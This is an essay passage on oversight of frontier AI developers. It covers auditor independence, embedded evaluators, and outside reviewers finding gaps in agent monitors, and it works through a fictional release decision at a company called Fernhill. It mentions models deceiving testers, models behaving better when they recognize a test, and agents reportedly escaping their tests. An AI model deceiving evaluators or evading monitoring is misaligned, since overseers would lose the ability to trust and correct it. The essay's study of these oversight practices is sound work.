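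The Accord is voluntary, and a company that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as a factory was under Gujarat's old rules. It can choose whoever seems easiest to satisfy, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The signatories could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

Assigning auditors at random to frontier AI developers would be harder than in Gujarat, where more than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the experiment. Few organizations can assess a frontier model, and a company may reasonably refuse to share its secrets with one that has weak security or also works for a rival. But a fund could still prevent a company from dismissing an auditor whose findings it disliked.

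### Too close or too far away

Even an unpaid reviewer may become less critical. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Someone who spends four months in a company's offices will hear its explanations every day and may come to find them obvious. The reviewer's organization also needs the company to invite it back. Barkett and colleagues therefore want evaluators whose access and funding don't depend on the developers they evaluate.

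The argument against keeping reviewers at a distance is that they see too little to be useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show how a company monitors its models or responds to odd behaviour, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Apollo has an interest in this argument, which in effect advertises its own services as an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports the point about timing.

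The Gujarat results suggest that reviewers don't have to choose between access and independence. Auditors under the new rules went into the same factories as before, but became more honest because someone other than the factories assigned, paid and checked them. Reviewers of AI companies face the trade-off mainly because the company they are reviewing grants them access. A law or a common agreement could change that.

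Better incentives would not correct a blind spot that reviewers share with the company, though. Gujarat's auditors knew what they were supposed to measure, and mostly needed a reason to report it. A reviewer of an AI company can be honest and still accept the company's view of which risks matter, especially if many reviewers and developers learned the subject in the same places. The experiment did not test for that problem. A company could reduce it by including someone from another field, such as an accident investigator, and by letting reviewers choose some of their own questions. METR will be able to do some of this by setting its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has chosen.

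Measuring what reviewers miss would also help. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Suppose a third party plants 20 known failures in a set of transcripts and the reviewer finds 15, or 75%. If the reviewer also finds 30 real failures, there are probably about 40 real failures in all (30 ÷ 0.75), so the reviewer missed about ten. The estimate assumes that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, and it will be too low if they are harder to find.

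### Have outside reviews changed any decisions?

So far, outside reviews have changed documents and exposed technical weaknesses more clearly than they have changed decisions. METR (2025) asked for further evidence while reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Anthropic revised the report several times during the review. The same month, METR (2025) published the 17 recommendations it had made about OpenAI's safety tests for its gpt-oss models, six of them highly urgent. Judging the effect of such recommendations also requires knowing how many the company adopted before release.

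METR has publicly disagreed with a company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. It criticized a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that its reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is some evidence against the fear that access makes reviewers compliant. But the criticism came about three months after the report, too late to affect any decision that had relied on the report.

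Outside reviewers have produced their clearest practical results by trying to break the systems they review. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. OpenAI's rule about pausing after a severe alert depends on its monitors, so finding a gap in them could matter more than giving a general opinion about the company's culture.

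None of these reviews is known to have delayed a release. NPR reported that METR's November assessment of Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation, but such calls put only indirect pressure on a company. In Gujarat, truthful reports probably reduced pollution because they went to a regulator that could punish polluters. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the board committee that can halt a release, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce's six weeks began in early December, and Apollo's work will run into 2027, so it is too early to know whether the committee will ever halt a release because of an outside reviewer's findings.

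## A release decision worked through

For now, a company's own people decide whether to release a model. In the example below, twelve of them work through one such decision using remedies from the earlier cases. The company, the people and the numbers are all fictional.

A developer called Fernhill plans to release its newest model, Fern 7, next Tuesday. The model has passed every test in Fernhill's safety framework, and a rival launched a similar model on Monday. Twelve people will meet on Thursday to decide, with Ruth, the head of product, in the chair. The testers can't explain two results:

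- In 3 of 400 long tasks, the model's activity log went blank for several minutes while the model kept working.
- Fern 7 deceived testers in 0.4% of trials on a deception test, compared with 6% for Fern 6. Nobody had changed anything that should have made such a difference.

The deception score looks like good news, so nobody is in a hurry to investigate it.

### Before the meeting

Fernhill adopted a rule before it began training Fern 7. If a test of deception, monitoring or containment gives a result that nobody can explain, Fernhill delays the release. An explanation counts only if someone has used it to reproduce the result or make it go away. The rule is limited to these tests because a large model does something odd every day, and it sets a standard for explanations because somebody can always think of a story to account for a result.

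*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing most of this work before the final training run, partly to avoid commercial pressure to compromise as a release deadline approaches. If Fernhill had written its rule this week, everyone would have argued about it with Fern 7 in mind.

The release is therefore already on hold, and anyone who wants to go ahead on Tuesday has to show why it is safe. Omar, who runs safety assurance and gets no bonus for launches, can keep it on hold for ten working days. To extend the hold, he needs a board committee's agreement. He can't approve a release, so Ruth remains responsible for launching.

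On Tuesday all twelve people receive the same file, including the transcripts behind both odd results. On Wednesday they privately answer three questions. Would you release next Tuesday or delay? How many of the twelve, including you, would delay? If you would delay, for how long and why?

Seven of the twelve people would delay the release, but the average guess was that only three would. The seven doubters guessed four on average and the other five guessed 1.6, which gives (7 × 4 + 5 × 1.6) ÷ 12 = 3. Even the doubters thought they were outnumbered, so this is pluralistic ignorance. An average guess of seven would have pointed to silence instead, meaning that people knew how common the doubts were but didn't voice them.

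Ruth opens the meeting by showing everyone all the answers. Four people want a week, two want three weeks, and one wants to wait until somebody explains the deception score. If she had shown only the most common answer, the last person might have settled for a week.

### In the room

Before giving her own opinion, Ruth asks everyone to imagine that it is March and Fernhill has had to withdraw the model. They spend five minutes writing down reasons, then read them out one at a time, with Ruth going last. In Klein's version, the project manager goes first. Having the boss go last seems safer, because people can't trim their lists to match the boss's, but the premortem studies described earlier did not compare the two orders.

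One of the 19 reasons is new to everybody. The questions in the deception test may have leaked into the training data, in which case the model has learned the right answers. Everyone was pleased with the score, and nobody had thought to question it before.

Ruth then asks who wants to argue for a delay. Ines, who ran the deception test, volunteers and gets 15 minutes. If nobody had volunteered, even after learning that seven people favoured a delay, Ruth should have suspected that they were afraid of her. Omar could then have read out the written reasons, and Ruth could have looked for dissenters among the contractors who tested the model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some government dissent channels are open only to direct employees, which would be a serious gap at a company that relies on outside testers.

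Next, the group looks up the blank logs in Fernhill's record of past exceptions:

| Model | Tasks with blank logs | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern 4 | 1 of 1,000 | Held the release for two days | Probably a network fault |
| Fern 5 | 2 of 800 | Released on time | The known network fault |
| Fern 6 | 2 of 500 | Released on time | Known issue |
| Fern 7 | 3 of 400 | Not yet decided | |

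The rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.75%, but with so few cases this could be chance. If the true rate had never changed, there would still be about a one in ten chance of at least three of the eight blank logs falling in Fern 7's tests. The reasons given for the logs are more worrying, because a fault that was "probably" in the network became "the known network fault" one model later without anyone testing the idea. This is normalization of deviance, and a poll would have missed it because people were sincerely unworried about the logs.

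By Friday evening, someone who favours release has to answer each objection in writing, stating the evidence, whether the plan will change, and what would change the answer. "Our rival will take our customers" is a legitimate concern about waiting, but it doesn't explain why the logs went blank.

Two OpenAI employees reportedly got an answer of that kind. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), they emailed top executives months before the company's agents escaped their tests, because they thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. Even if that was true, it did not address whether the monitoring was good enough.

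At Fernhill, Omar keeps the release on hold. Four working days later, engineers reproduce the blank logs by filling a disk, which shows that the network was not to blame. They fix the fault in an afternoon. Ines writes new questions for the deception test, and on these Fern 7 deceives testers 5% of the time, about as often as Fern 6. The old questions had indeed leaked. Fernhill corrects its safety report and releases the model eight working days late.

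The delay stopped Fernhill from announcing that its new model deceived people 15 times less often than the old one. It didn't prevent a disaster, and most such delays won't, even if the procedure works.

### How much support each step has

| Step | Main problem it addresses | Evidence | Use at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private poll, with results shown to the group | Pluralistic ignorance | Moderate: randomized trials, but none on a product release | No known case |
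| Premortem before the leader speaks | Functional stupidity | Mixed: better risk-spotting in one small experiment, little sign that plans change | No known case |
| Search for real dissenters | Silence and functional stupidity | Good in laboratories, where dissent costs nothing | OpenAI heard its testers' doubts about a ChatGPT update in 2025, then launched anyway |
| Log of exceptions | Normalization of deviance | Case histories only | Anthropic lists changes to its policy, but not each decision that a rule doesn't apply |
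| Written answer to each objection | Silence from people who think speaking up is useless | Weak: no trial has isolated its effect | California requires large developers to update staff who report serious dangers |
| Named person who can stop the release | Silence, and normalization if the person is independent | Case histories only | OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release |
| Delay by default | Normalization of deviance | Case histories and a similar practice in software | OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers severe alerts, not releases |

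The software practice is the **error budget**, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes in discussing what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters. Engineers who run large internet services agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service may be down 0.1% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes. Once the service has used that up, the engineers hold back new features. Managers can often override the rule, but they then have to hold a formal review, so an override takes extra work.

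Kroll and colleagues think error budgets work because leaders commit to them before they are under pressure to launch. But an internet company loses customers when its service goes down, so the budget also serves the company's long-term interests. Where safety costs a company money even in the long run, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation or other outside pressure will have to enforce the commitment.

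### Published proposals and current rules

Much of Fernhill's structure resembles the one Campos and colleagues propose, which borrows from banking, aviation and other industries. In their proposal, a senior manager owns each risk, and a chief risk officer challenges those managers but makes no risk decisions. Omar has more power than that officer because he can stop a release. But he can't approve one, so he never has to defend an approval, which preserves most of the separation Campos and colleagues want.

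They also recommend that staff keep a continuously updated register of each risk's owner, level, safeguards and planned actions. The register isn't enough to detect normalization if people overwrite old entries. Fernhill found its untested explanation only because it had kept the earlier wording.

Their advice on culture is less detailed. They want staff to feel able to raise concerns and to have anonymous ways to report problems, and they want leaders to talk seriously about safety, but they say little about how a company that lacks these things could get them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) don't address this either in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, because they left out governance to keep their long list of problems manageable.

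Companies' safety frameworks describe how decisions get made better than they describe who can object. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the 12 companies at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model. But seven scored 10% or less for having anyone to challenge management, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group. The closest match to Fernhill's poll is in xAI's framework, which mentions possibly surveying employees on "important future developments in AI" but doesn't commit the company to doing so or refer to a particular release.

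Most frameworks probably wouldn't have delayed Fern 7. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the safeguards for them are ready, but blank logs and a surprisingly good deception score aren't capabilities.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer, because it treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Evaluators could treat a deception score the same way, as a lower bound on how deceptive the model is likely to be, but the framework doesn't suggest this.

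### Fear, ritual and delay

Twelve people is a small group for a secret poll. If five of them have already argued for release in public, and the poll finds seven in favour of delay, everyone can work out who the seven are. Written reasons are even easier to trace, since they may include details that only one or two people know.

A standard way to protect people who answer sensitive questions is to randomize some of the answers. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second coin decides the answer. Nobody can tell what any one person thinks, but the organizers can estimate the total. With 1,000 people the estimate is good. With 12 it is typically off by about three, so a true count of seven could easily come out as four or ten. Fernhill would do better to have an outsider collect the answers, and to poll everyone who worked on testing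 the model as well as the people at the meeting.

Even so, people will answer honestly only if they trust the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI told NPR that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what gets people fired have a reason to give the answer that seems safest for them in a poll of twelve.

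The poll is probably most needed at a company where people are afraid to speak openly, but their fear would also make it least informative there. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the claim that many staff at the two companies doubt that their most powerful models can be released safely. These sources can't show whether "many" means a tenth of the staff or most of them. A poll that employees trusted could, but some of the people who spoke to a reporter might not have told their employer the same thing.

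Kroll and colleagues object more broadly, citing the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture as something they can install, like a computer's operating system. A company can adopt all of Fernhill's steps and still have managers who want to hear only good news. The steps would then be what Kroll and colleagues, quoting the accounting scholar Michael Power, call "expensive but meaningless rituals".

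Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff reportedly ran the right check, a stress test which found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. They then changed the assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss because rates had risen, and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

Fernhill could go wrong in the same way by redefining "unexplained" whenever a launch is at stake. Omar should therefore publish to all staff how often the default delay applied, how often someone waived it, and who. If it applied to ten releases and managers waived it every time, the company has no rule in practice. Other signs that the process has become a ritual are written answers dated after the decision and a premortem list that repeats the previous one almost word for word.

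The procedure also delays releases. Suppose one in 25 unexplained results points to a serious problem, and each result takes eight days to investigate. The company will then accept an average of 200 days of delay for every serious problem it finds, or 400 if its investigations miss half of them. That much delay is worthwhile to prevent a break-in at another company, but hard to justify to prevent an embarrassing week of flattery from a chatbot. A developer could reasonably apply the rule only to tests connected with severe harm, as Fernhill did.

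Delaying a release also has drawbacks for customers. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, eWeek expected OpenAI's precautions to mean longer waits for new products. A delay sometimes leaves people using an older, less safe model.

Delaying the release also doesn't restrict internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so the twelve should decide separately whether to suspend internal use while they wait.

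### A trial of the procedure

A developer makes too few major releases to test the full procedure on releases alone. But it makes many smaller risk decisions, such as giving a model a new tool, expanding internal use or restarting a test after a fault. It could randomly assign half of these to the full procedure and the rest to its usual review. The most dangerous decisions should always get the full procedure and stay out of the trial, even though this leaves some doubt about whether the results apply to them.

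Before each review, the person in charge would give a provisional decision to someone outside the team. The main result would be how often the final decision differed from the provisional one. If 10% of decisions change after a usual review, the developer would need about 62 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 20%, it would need about 200 in each, so several developers might have to pool their results.

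Reviewers in both groups should take the private poll, but only those using the full procedure should see the results. The developer would then know how often pluralistic ignorance occurs in its ordinary reviews, a figure no AI company has published. But the same people will attend both kinds of review. Someone who learns from one poll that colleagues share their doubts may speak up in the next ordinary meeting, which would make the procedure look less effective than it is. Assigning whole teams, rather than single decisions, to one kind of review would reduce this problem if the company has enough teams.

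The procedure may change decisions without improving them, so the developer also needs cases where somebody knows the right answer. It could take 40 old decisions, hide how they turned out, and add a serious flaw to the evidence in 20 of them. Teams that had not worked on the originals would review them. Half the teams would use the procedure, and each case would go to one team that uses it and one that doesn't. Suppose the usual reviews delay 9 of the 20 flawed cases and 3 of the 20 sound ones, while the full procedure delays 16 of the flawed cases and 8 of the sound ones. The procedure has then caught seven more problems but also caused five more needless delays, and managers can judge whether that is worth it. People will be more willing to object in a rehearsal than when their own launch is at stake, so the real decisions still matter more as evidence.

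The developer should write down in advance what would make it drop a step. For example, it could stop showing groups their poll results if, in a large enough trial, groups that saw the results went on to change no more decisions than groups that took the poll without seeing them. Testing this would need a further comparison in which the groups differ only in whether they see the results.
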